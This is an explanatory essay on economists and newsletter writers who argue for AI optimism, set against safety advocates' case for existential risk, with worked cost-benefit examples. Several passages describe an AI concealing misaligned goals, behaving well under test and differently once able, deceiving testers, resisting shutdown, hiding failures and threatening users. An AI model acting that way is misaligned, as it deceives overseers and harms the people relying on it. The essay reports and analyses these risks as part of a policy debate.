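# The case for AI optimism in policy newsletters and economics blogs

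## Who are the AI optimists of the newsletters and economics blogs?

AI optimists are writers who expect the benefits of artificial intelligence to outweigh its harms so clearly that nobody should slow its development. Since 2023, a group of them has made this case mostly in newsletters and on economics blogs. They are economists and policy analysts rather than computer scientists, and they argue against safety advocates, who think the chance of an AI catastrophe is high enough to justify special rules or restraint. Much of the disagreement is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects.

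### The writers

The best known is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. He and a colleague, Alex Tabarrok, started the blog Marginal Revolution in August 2003. In *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary* (2023), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen recalled hoping for 5,000 readers, most of them academics. The blog became one of the most widely read in economics and has published four or five posts a day for most of its life. Cowen's posts are short and often cryptic. He described his style as "assume the reader knows everything and give them nothing", so opponents have to reconstruct much of his argument about AI.

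Cowen's enthusiasm for AI grew out of his older work on growth. As The Economist's *Tyler Cowen, the man who wants to know everything* (2025) recounted, he and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that governments should not discount harms to future people merely because they come later. Cowen concluded that growth matters enormously, because its gains compound and later generations inherit them. In 2011 he argued that the United States had been in a "great stagnation" since the oil shock of 1973, and that only new technology would end it. Someone who believes both things will see delaying a major technology as very harmful. In March 2023 Cowen published an essay arguing for going ahead with AI because nobody can forecast a change this large. The essay set off much of the later argument with safety advocates.

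Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, has written the blog Overcoming Bias since 2006. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of halting AI development, also wrote for it in its early years. In 2008 the two argued at length over whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and much of the present dispute continues that argument.

Dean Ball came to the subject later, from policy work. He has a history degree and spent about ten years at think tanks before he launched the newsletter Hyperdimensional in January 2024. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, traced Ball's rise to his early criticism of SB 1047. That 2024 California bill would have required developers of large AI models to test them for safety and made the developers liable for harms. Labenz never fully agreed with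 Ball about the bill but credited him with moderating his criticism as legislators amended it. Ball's views on regulation have continued to change since then.

Noah Smith taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote columns for Bloomberg before he began writing his newsletter, Noahpinion, full time in late 2021. In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he calls himself a center-left liberal and his newsletter "techno-optimist", meaning that he thinks new technology will matter more than most people realize and will be "usually, though not always, better for the human race". His examples are vaccines and green energy. He is hopeful about AI but doesn't expect miracles. In Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he treated even modest AI as a gamble worth taking when the alternative was stagnation.

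James Pethokoukis, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right Washington think tank, writes Faster, Please!, a newsletter whose title sums up his position. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, co-wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), which treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction, and he uses formal economic models to study AI risk. John Cochrane, a finance economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, writes The Grumpy Economist and distrusts regulators generally. He also appears on Hoover's talk show GoodFellows, whose episode *Complicated Legacy* (2026) covered Iran, AI guardrails and Homer. Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, is the most combative of the group. In 2024 he became head of Alliance for the Future, a new Washington organization that campaigned against limits on AI.

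Matthew Yglesias, who co-founded the news site Vox and now writes the newsletter Slow Boring, partly agrees with each camp. He shares the optimists' enthusiasm for growth and their impatience with rules that stop people from building things, but he has long taken the possibility of AI catastrophe seriously.

### The critics and the argument for catastrophe

The optimists' most persistent critics are rationalists, a circle of writers around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten who have argued about AI risk since the 2000s. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes Astral Codex Ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card-game player, writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which includes a very long weekly roundup of AI news.

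All three are friendly to markets and to most technology, so they have more in common than their disagreements suggest to outsiders. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a broadly pro-development document that Ball had largely drafted. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz disliked the plan's rhetoric but judged its proposals "far superior" to the rhetoric.

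Rationalist writers like to state their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Alexander put his at about 33 percent in 2023, while Yudkowsky is nearly certain of catastrophe if companies build superhuman AI with anything like present methods. These figures are personal judgments, because there are no past cases to base them on, and several of the optimists doubt that they mean anything.

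Two more terms come up constantly. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators often define it by the computation or money used in training. SB 1047, for example, set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million.

The standard argument for catastrophe starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and assumes they will succeed. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well on its training tasks, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same good behavior, so developers cannot be sure which ones the model has. Having more resources and not being switched off help with almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goal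 would therefore have reason to behave well in tests and differently once it had the means, and ordinary trial and error might give no warning. Meanwhile, competition between companies and between countries pushes developers to release systems before they have solved this problem. If those systems outmatch the people supervising them, humans could lose control permanently. Even if humans keep control, a model with expert knowledge of biology could help a small group of people start a pandemic.

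### Three views of what AI will do

People reject this argument at different steps. Some reject it at the start because they think AI is much weaker than its sellers claim. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna dismiss talk of both extinction and miracle cures as salesmanship. Skeptics of this kind and AI optimists both reject predictions of doom, but they disagree about nearly everything else. The optimists mostly accept that the technology will be very powerful and reject the argument at a later step, because they think AI will also be good, or at least that people will manage it. Safety advocates also think it will be powerful, but that it may be catastrophic.

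The optimists agree with safety advocates that AI will be powerful, because great hopes and great fears about AI both depend on it. An AI system that can do original biology might cure diseases and might also design new ones. An optimist who forecasts an economic transformation therefore cannot dismiss the danger by saying that AI will be too weak to cause it. The optimist has to argue about other things, such as whether AI systems' goals will really go wrong, whether institutions will adapt in time, and what would be lost by restraining AI.

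Cowen did once argue that AI was weaker than claimed. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* excerpts an interview he gave to the magazine The Point shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Asked about the scenario in which AI turns people into paper clips (a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a trivial goal without limit), he said he saw no evidence for it: "It doesn't think. It's a predictive language model." In the same interview, he predicted that AI would write about half of all computer code within roughly two years and give everyone a tutor in almost any subject. The two positions are compatible, since a good tutor need not be able to act in the physical world, but an objection based on AI's current weakness becomes less convincing with every new model.

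By 2026 Cowen was writing from the opposite premise. His column page, The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen*, lists a February piece announcing a historic breakthrough as AI systems start to write their own code, and a March piece warning that America's enemies will not slow down even if America does. Safety advocates fear AI that speeds up the building of better AI more than anything else, but Cowen sees it as a reason to keep going.

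Ball's recent work shows the common ground more clearly. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, which he adapted for OpenAI's website, he attacked what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus", the shared assumption that AI will surpass human intelligence and that machines will inevitably replace people in running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged the audience to reject the idea that this is inevitable. He still expects AI to become more capable. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, opens with AI systems finding critical flaws in core internet infrastructure and predicts that another ability with both good and bad uses will follow "soon enough".

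Smith and Hanson are a little closer to the skeptics than Cowen or Ball is, because their optimism depends partly on expecting slower change. In the Empiricrafting conversation, Smith said that land use and energy limit how fast digital intelligence can raise physical output. Hanson long expected human-level AI to take many decades.

### Readers in government and ties to AI companies

Readership figures are patchy. The newsletter directory SideStack lists more than 450,000 free subscribers and more than 10,000 paying ones for Smith's *Noahpinion*, and another directory, Reletter, puts the paying subscribers in the tens of thousands. Neither count measures how many people open the posts.

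Who reads them probably matters more. During the financial crisis, the US Treasury invited economics bloggers, including Cowen and Tabarrok, to talk with Timothy Geithner and other senior officials. The Economist reported in early 2025 that Cowen's readers included staff of DOGE, Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team. He also has an audience among Democrats. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Jon Finer interviewed him on their podcast, The Long Game, as a guide to the forces reshaping world politics.

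Ball's newsletter led to a job in government. In November 2024, a week or two after Trump's election victory, he published a post setting out the AI policies he would pursue. People about to join the administration read it and got in touch, he told Labenz, and through them he met Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser and offered him a job. Ball started in mid-April 2025 at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a small agency with no formal power over other departments. The office had to write the AI Action Plan, and for most of the process Ball did the drafting. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said this mattered because agencies sent in contradictory comments, and whoever "holds the pen" decides between them. He was settling these disputes some fifteen months after his first newsletter.

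The writers' institutional ties overlap. Cowen is chairman and faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason. Ball was a research fellow there until he left for the White House. After four months in government, he joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, in August 2025, and he is still a nonresident fellow there. On July 6, 2026, he became Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, where his team works on both legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. Ball's *Biography* also lists an advisory role at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and whose work safety advocates value.

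Cowen sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications* reported the council's creation in April 2025 and said it would cover labor markets, growth and wider social effects. The council has ten economists. Another member, Anton Korinek, told Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, that his role was to guide research and comment on the company's economic assessments. In a 2026 column for The Free Press, Cowen attacked a federal order that had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and he disclosed his connection to the company in the second paragraph. His grant programs have also received money from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build AI.

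Ball's move drew more criticism. TNW (2026) observed that when the architect of the government's AI plan joins a leading AI company, it becomes harder to tell writing the rules from benefiting from them, though its reporter also called him a frequent critic of the industry. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, noted in *Dean Ball* that he and OpenAI had both opposed SB 1047 and that both favor preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. Ball took his position on SB 1047 two years before OpenAI hired him, so the job cannot explain it. His writing since OpenAI hired him calls for more careful reading. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he told readers that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his posts and that he could publicly disagree with the company, but he warned that he might have to stay silent about lawsuits against it and about its unreleased products.

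## Is radical uncertainty a reason not to act on AI extinction risk?

Cowen published his essay on Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, under the title "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", and The Free Press later reprinted it. It rests on radical uncertainty, which means uncertainty so deep that nobody can give well-founded probabilities. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued in roughly these steps:

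1. Most Americans now alive have known only American dominance abroad and slow technological change at home. AI ends the slow change, and events in Ukraine or Taiwan may end the dominance.
2. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would do. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution, but also the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.
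3. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. The right response is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction.
4. People who argue about the future at length talk themselves into pessimism. A catastrophe takes one word to describe ("boom!"), while a working society is hard to picture in detail, so a long argument makes doom look more certain than it is.
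5. The old stability is ending whatever anyone decides about AI. Nobody can choose to stay put, and the real question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval.
6. AI offers a lot in return: cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a longer American lead over China. Governments that cannot revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine will not agree to slow down together.
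7. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen expected AI to cause a great deal of harmful disruption. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program. He gave no probability for extinction. He called it a "distant possibility" and said the same of every other future anyone might imagine.

The next day, Smith (2023) called the post very good but rejected one of its premises, objecting that people had already been living with radical technological change for more than a decade. If so, there was no period of calm for AI to end, and people have to judge AI on its own costs and benefits.

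### Counting possible futures

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine, and he named this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He wrote that people had made the same mistake about when AI would arrive, assuming that an unknown date must be distant. He then looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and came up with three possibilities.

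Perhaps Cowen was relying on base rates. Humanity has survived every invention so far, so anyone who predicts that the next one will kill everybody needs strong evidence, and under radical uncertainty nobody has it. Alexander answered by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it will do, and there are no earlier starships to learn from, but ignoring it would be foolish. Past cases also support opposite conclusions about AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0 percent. But Alexander also counted about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species arose, and each time its predecessor died out, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Neither comparison is close, because earlier inventions couldn't act on their own and none of the earlier species designed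 and trained its successor.

Alexander also considered the argument that extinction might seem to have a 1 percent probability if it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes of AI. That figure depends entirely on how someone divides up the futures. If a person gives equal weight to three outcomes, in which AI goes well, goes badly or kills everyone, extinction gets 33 percent. If the person splits the good outcome into 98 varieties (AI cures cancer first, AI cures malaria first, and so on), extinction becomes one of 100 outcomes and gets 1 percent. Splitting extinction into 98 causes of death instead raises it to 98 percent. Equal weights make sense for the faces of a die because the faces are physically alike, but descriptions of the future have no such symmetry.

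Extinction could be likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely, because many different scenarios could lead to it. On a European roulette wheel, each number has a chance of about 2.7 percent, but red comes up almost half the time because 18 of the 37 pockets are red.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, argued that a system much smarter and faster than people, able to copy itself and given a goal, will by default take control of the future, and that most of the futures it might bring about contain little that people value. The argument does not require a detailed account of how humanity dies. He thought that broad predictions of this kind could have worked before. Someone who watched early humans master fire could have guessed that they would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals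 need, without foreseeing any later invention.

The fire example is a good answer to Cowen's claim about history, since a prediction can be useful and still miss every detail, but it is a weaker reason to expect doom. Mowshowitz asks readers to consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and observes that few of them would suit humans. He too is treating possibilities as equally likely. But companies train models toward behavior that people want rather than picking minds at random. The dispute is about how well that training will work on systems more capable than their supervisors, and radical uncertainty does not settle it either way.

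The last argument Alexander considered was that a claim nobody can prove has a probability of zero. He compared this to doctors who found no studies showing that the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public to relax, even though they also had no evidence that it couldn't. His own rule for total ignorance was to say 50 percent, and he wanted a specific argument from anyone who gave another number. That rule has the same defect as counting scenarios, because it divides the possibilities in two and gives each equal weight.

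Alexander had reached his own estimate of 33 percent after long thought, so it did not depend on the rule. He complained that Astral Codex Ten readers could not tell what Cowen believed. A "distant possibility" might mean 1 percent or 33 percent, and those probabilities warrant very different policies.

On March 30, Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling the post a "gross misrepresentation" and listing what Alexander had left out. He said that AI development was "happening anyway" across many institutions, that officials in Washington were not alarmed, that China would continue if America stopped, and that researchers could not make AI safer until they had seen more of the progress. He also said Alexander had ignored "Knightian uncertainty" (situations where nobody can calculate the odds, named after the economist Frank Knight) and Friedrich Hayek,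 who argued that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered through a society. In May, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen shared a summary of his case in which the burden of proof lay with the "worriers", who were too willing to empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

Most of these points are about whether anyone can reduce the risk and what we would have to give up to do so, not how likely extinction is. They make a better argument than the one about unlikely scenarios, as a small calculation shows.

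### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a safeguard against AI catastrophe. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the safeguard, *f* the fraction by which the safeguard cuts that probability, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard pays when

*p* × *f* × *L* > *c*

Suppose human extinction would be a loss of $100 trillion, which is a very low estimate, and a safeguard that costs $50 billion would cut the risk by a tenth. If the probability of extinction without the safeguard, *p*, is 1 percent, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.1 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is twice the cost. The safeguard breaks even when *p* is 0.5 percent.

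Now suppose officials are unsure about *p*. They think there is a 90 percent chance that the danger is imaginary and *p* is zero, and a 10 percent chance that *p* is 10 percent. The average is still 1 percent, so the expected benefit is still $100 billion. Because the benefit rises in proportion to *p*, the expected benefit depends only on the average, however widely the estimates vary.

Uncertainty can even strengthen the case for the safeguard. An official who is sure that *p* is 0.1 percent should reject it, because the benefit is only $10 billion. If the same official admits a one-in-ten chance that safety advocates are right and *p* is 10 percent, the average rises to about 1.1 percent and the safeguard's expected benefit is about twice its cost.

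Uncertainty about *f* can weaken the case for acting when the safeguard might raise the risk. Suppose *p* is 1 percent, and officials see a 60 percent chance that the safeguard cuts the risk by a tenth and a 40 percent chance that it raises the risk by a tenth, perhaps by giving the lead to a less careful developer. The average cut is then only 2 percent, and the expected benefit falls to $20 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs.

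| Belief about *p* | Belief about *f* | Expected benefit | Worth $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | cuts risk by 10% | $100 billion | yes |
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 10% | cuts risk by 10% | $100 billion | yes |
| 1% | 60% chance it cuts risk by 10%, 40% chance it raises risk by 10% | $20 billion | no |
| 1% | even chance of either | zero | no |
| 10% | 60% chance it cuts risk by 10%, 40% chance it raises risk by 10% | $200 billion | yes |

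A high *p* can therefore justify a safeguard that is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. If the average *f* is zero or negative, no value of *p* can justify the safeguard, and a higher *p* makes a harmful safeguard worse.

Averages can also mislead when *p* and *f* are linked. For example, a testing rule might work on obedient models but fail on models clever enough to deceive the testers. Its average *f* could be fairly high, but *f* would be close to zero in the cases where *p* is high, so the rule would be worth little.

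Long before he wrote about AI risk, Cowen (2006) argued in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* that radical uncertainty about the distant future should not stop people from judging choices by their consequences. Some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when estimates of the long run vary enormously, and even a slight idea of some major consequences weakens the case for giving up on such judgments. An AI optimist can therefore point to near-term benefits, while a safety advocate can reply that extinction is a major consequence of which people have at least a slight idea.

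### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The formula still needs a number for *p*. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more carefully than Cowen did against supplying one. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examined the ways a forecaster might justify an estimate. Insurers use records of similar events, but there are none for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

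That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more. Past accuracy cannot show who is right about events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a perfect forecaster and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. On one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

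In the example above, whether the safeguard is worth its cost depends on which median is used. At 3 percent it is worth $300 billion, and at 0.38 percent it is worth $38 billion, less than it costs. An equally effective safeguard that cost $5 billion would be worth its cost on either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also make a moral argument, absent from Cowen's essay, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

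They also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if the whole subject was so uncertain, and the same question applies to Cowen.

### A stronger version of Cowen's argument

A defender of Cowen can drop the claim that extinction is improbable and argue from *f* instead. Nobody knows whether a major restraint on AI, such as a long pause, would raise or lower the danger. It might give China the lead, or leave researchers with only weak models to study, so that they learn little about controlling strong ones. It would also give governments new powers that they could misuse, and delay AI's help against other existential risks. The average *f* could therefore be close to zero or negative, while the cost is large and certain. Alignment research costs far less and is less likely to backfire. This argument explains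 how Cowen could both urge people to go ahead with AI and want to pay for alignment work.

This position is coherent but no longer agnostic, because it depends on forecasts about Chinese developers, the progress of safety research and the behavior of governments, which other people can dispute with evidence. Cowen also predicted that the good from AI would "considerably outweigh the bad", but he cannot know that if he cannot foresee AI's long-run effects.

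The point about China does not make the danger small, either. Mowshowitz illustrated this with numbers he did not endorse. If AI built in America had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and AI built in China had a 75 percent chance, America might be right to go first, but it would still be taking a 50 percent risk of extinction. He wanted people who made that choice to admit the risk.

Irreversibility is a harder problem for Cowen. A government that wrongly restrains AI can lift the restraint later, and people will get most of the benefits after a delay, but nobody can reverse an extinction. That makes it worth giving something up to keep both choices open while evidence comes in. Economists have studied this trade-off with formal models of waiting and learning. Cowen anticipated being asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and replied that people would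 soon face radical uncertainty anyway. Mowshowitz answered that if everyone on Earth had to board some plane eventually, he would start working on airplane safety.

Delay can do permanent harm too. People die waiting for treatments that AI might have found, and a country that loses a technological lead may never regain it. A government that pauses AI too early may also lose the chance to pause it later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose writing on alignment Cowen had praised in the post attacking Alexander, made this point in a footnote to *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He thought many ways of slowing AI were "one-shot" because America had only a limited lead over its rivals to lose. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given up some of that lead when models were not yet dangerous, and companies would have used the time to prepare larger training runs.

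Aschenbrenner wanted to keep options open by preparing to stop later if necessary. Independent testers would examine each powerful new model, and companies would promise to withhold any model that could cause a catastrophe and failed its safety checks. He also wanted a crash program of alignment research, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. He agreed with Cowen about deep uncertainty, about China and even about going ahead with AI development. But he put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5 percent over 20 years and found that frightening enough to justify these measures.

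Aschenbrenner also pointed out that a year before the essay, Cowen had been just as dismissive of forecasts that human-level AI might arrive soon. Many of the people who had correctly predicted rapid progress, he observed, were building the systems themselves and were now worried about controlling them. He compared Cowen's change in attitude to that of Germany's health minister, who also advised doing nothing and who, as he recalled, went from calling Covid nothing to worry about to calling it unstoppable in about two days in March 2020.

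The record is decent evidence against complete agnosticism, since some people did foresee something important about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Normal Tech that nobody would believe an accurate election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to publish them, but it does not show that people who predict progress well can also predict catastrophe.

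### Ball's rule about known facts

Dean Ball made a more modest argument from uncertainty in August 2024, after legislators had amended California's SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that public policy "should react to known facts", not to anyone's guesses about a technology whose path is "radically uncertain". He included the guesses of Cowen, Mowshowitz and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He allowed that a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was "a kind of evidence", but said it was not nearly enough.

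Ball accepted that AI might become so dangerous, within a month or within ten years, that releasing a model without government-mandated testing would be "wildly irresponsible". If it did, he wrote, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to limit foreseeable harm. But he denied that AI had reached that point and demanded a high burden of proof for changing the law. If new evidence appeared, he promised, "you can bet I'll update my views". His positions shifted over the next two years.

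The promise makes Ball's rule more useful than Cowen's agnosticism, because evidence can change the answer. But Ball did not say what evidence would be enough, and he did not keep strictly to the rule, because he made guesses that may be reasonable but are not known facts. He opened the post by asking readers to imagine a similar law for personal computers in 1984, and said everyone knew in their hearts that computing would have turned out worse. He also predicted that SB 1047 would probably make AI worse.

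A lawmaker who accepts only observed harms as evidence will act later than one who also accepts a test in which a model does something dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts computer models, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

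Some of the evidence that skeptics want may be impossible to provide in advance. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gave three reasons. If a person can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A sufficiently convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who knew of a practical way to kill everybody would be wise not to publish it. A real danger might therefore come without a detailed proof, just as an imaginary one would. The lack of a detailed scenario should count as weaker evidence against the risk than skeptics suppose, but it is not evidence for the risk either.

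Companies also hold much of the existing evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues noted that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. They added that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because the documents could be used in court. Governments that wait for more evidence before acting may therefore not get it for a long time.

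Their solution is to treat two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or document their own risk assessments. Thin evidence is a reason to act on these rules, because they produce more evidence. In the worked example, an incident report may do little to lower *p* by itself, but it gives officials better estimates of both *p* and *f*.

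Casper and colleagues were too quick to call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible". They acknowledged elsewhere that reporting rules can lead to heavier regulation later, but answered that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That answer will not reassure an optimist who thinks policymakers respond mainly to political pressure.

Governments still face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still called for policymakers to seek more transparency and reporting from frontier developers so that researchers could study the risks.

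## Why do many economists discount AI catastrophe?

Most economists have never studied AI catastrophe, so they judge its likelihood from what they know about technology, trade and firms. They usually arrive at a low prior, meaning they consider catastrophe unlikely before looking at the evidence specific to it. This reasoning works well for ordinary technologies, but safety advocates doubt that it will work for AI that can replace human labor entirely or act outside the law.

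### Technology's record

Cochrane expects AI to turn out much as earlier technologies did. In an essay that the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted, he predicted "radical changes, most for the better but not all" and said that people would adapt through competition, as they always have. Plenty of historical examples support him. Steam engines exploded and cars crashed, but people learned from the accidents and kept using the machines.

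This reasoning assumes that somebody survives each mistake and can correct it. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh partly blamed this assumption for economists' neglect of extinction. Economists study recessions, wars and floods, in which output falls and later recovers. Those recoveries are weak evidence about extinction, because nobody recovers from it.

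Learning from accidents also requires small accidents to come before large ones. Smith told Liron Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* that people rarely understand a big danger until a small version of it happens. The FBI watches bulk buyers of explosive fertilizer because of Timothy McVeigh's 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City, although any chemist could have calculated the risk beforehand. Smith therefore finds it reassuring when AI agents misbehave in minor ways.

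A society without human jobs could still learn from accidents, so this argument can hold even under full automation. It fails if society can't recover from the first serious accident, or if an AI system hides its failures until it no longer needs to. Cowen has said he prefers historical reasoning to "nine-part arguments". Aschenbrenner, who classed human-level AI as the most powerful weapon ever made, answered him with the history of weapons, which is less comforting than the history of machines.

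### Comparative advantage

Economists learn early that a weak producer and a strong one can both gain from trade. Suppose Ruth and Sam can each bake bread or catch fish, and Ruth is better at both.

| | Loaves per hour | Fish per hour | Loaves given up for each fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sam | 1 | 4 | ¼ |

Sam gives up less bread for each fish than Ruth does, so he has a comparative advantage in fishing. If a fish sells for half a loaf, Sam can fish for an hour and buy two loaves, twice what he could have baked. Ruth can bake those two loaves in 12 minutes and trade them for four fish that would have taken her 24 minutes to catch.

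Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied comparative advantage to a world where AI is better than people at everything. He thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people would still have well-paid jobs. In his example, an AI using a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Nobody would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient even though the AI is five times better at it. People in a very rich society might pay $2,000 for the appointment.

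The theory guarantees Sam a gain from trade but not a good living. Ruth won't pay more than one loaf for a fish, because at a higher price she would catch her own, so Sam can earn at most four loaves an hour. If Ruth becomes a thousand times better only at baking, his limit rises to 4,000 loaves. If she becomes a thousand times better at both baking and fishing, it stays at four. Human pay therefore keeps up with AI only if some human work remains relatively hard for AI. Smith cites a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall abruptly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

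Sam also depends on there being only one Ruth. Suppose she can copy herself and there is one good place to fish. A copy would catch ten fish an hour there. If the copy costs less than six fish an hour to run, its owner has more than four left to bid for the place, which is more than Sam could offer even if he gave up his entire catch.

Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but cars made better use of city land and of people's time. Cowen included horses in a 2013 list of the limits of comparative advantage: "They do indeed send horses to the glue factory, so to speak." Smith thinks people would compete with AI for energy, but he argues that AI also needs chips, which are very hard to make and which people don't need, and that governments would probably stop AI's owners from starving everyone else. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had called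 good jobs possible rather than certain, and he favored laws to keep data centers from taking too much land and energy. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence.

This argument is about jobs, and it bears on extinction only because a trading partner can be worth more alive than dead. Trade saves Ruth two loaves an hour, since she pays two loaves for fish that would have cost her four. If she seized Sam's fishing place for a copy of herself, she would gain ten fish an hour minus the cost of running the copy. She does better by robbing him unless that cost is more than eight fish. The theory of trade assumes that she can't rob him. Smith likewise assumes that humans own AI and keep its profits, though he listed among his worries that this might not hold.

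### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide progress into invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns the methods into products, and adoption, when people and organizations decide to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect transformative economic effects to take decades. They expect people and organizations to stay in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. They recommend making society resilient to AI's harms and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

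Cowen also expects delay, despite his larger hopes for AI. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he discussed why adoption may be a bigger bottleneck than intelligence.

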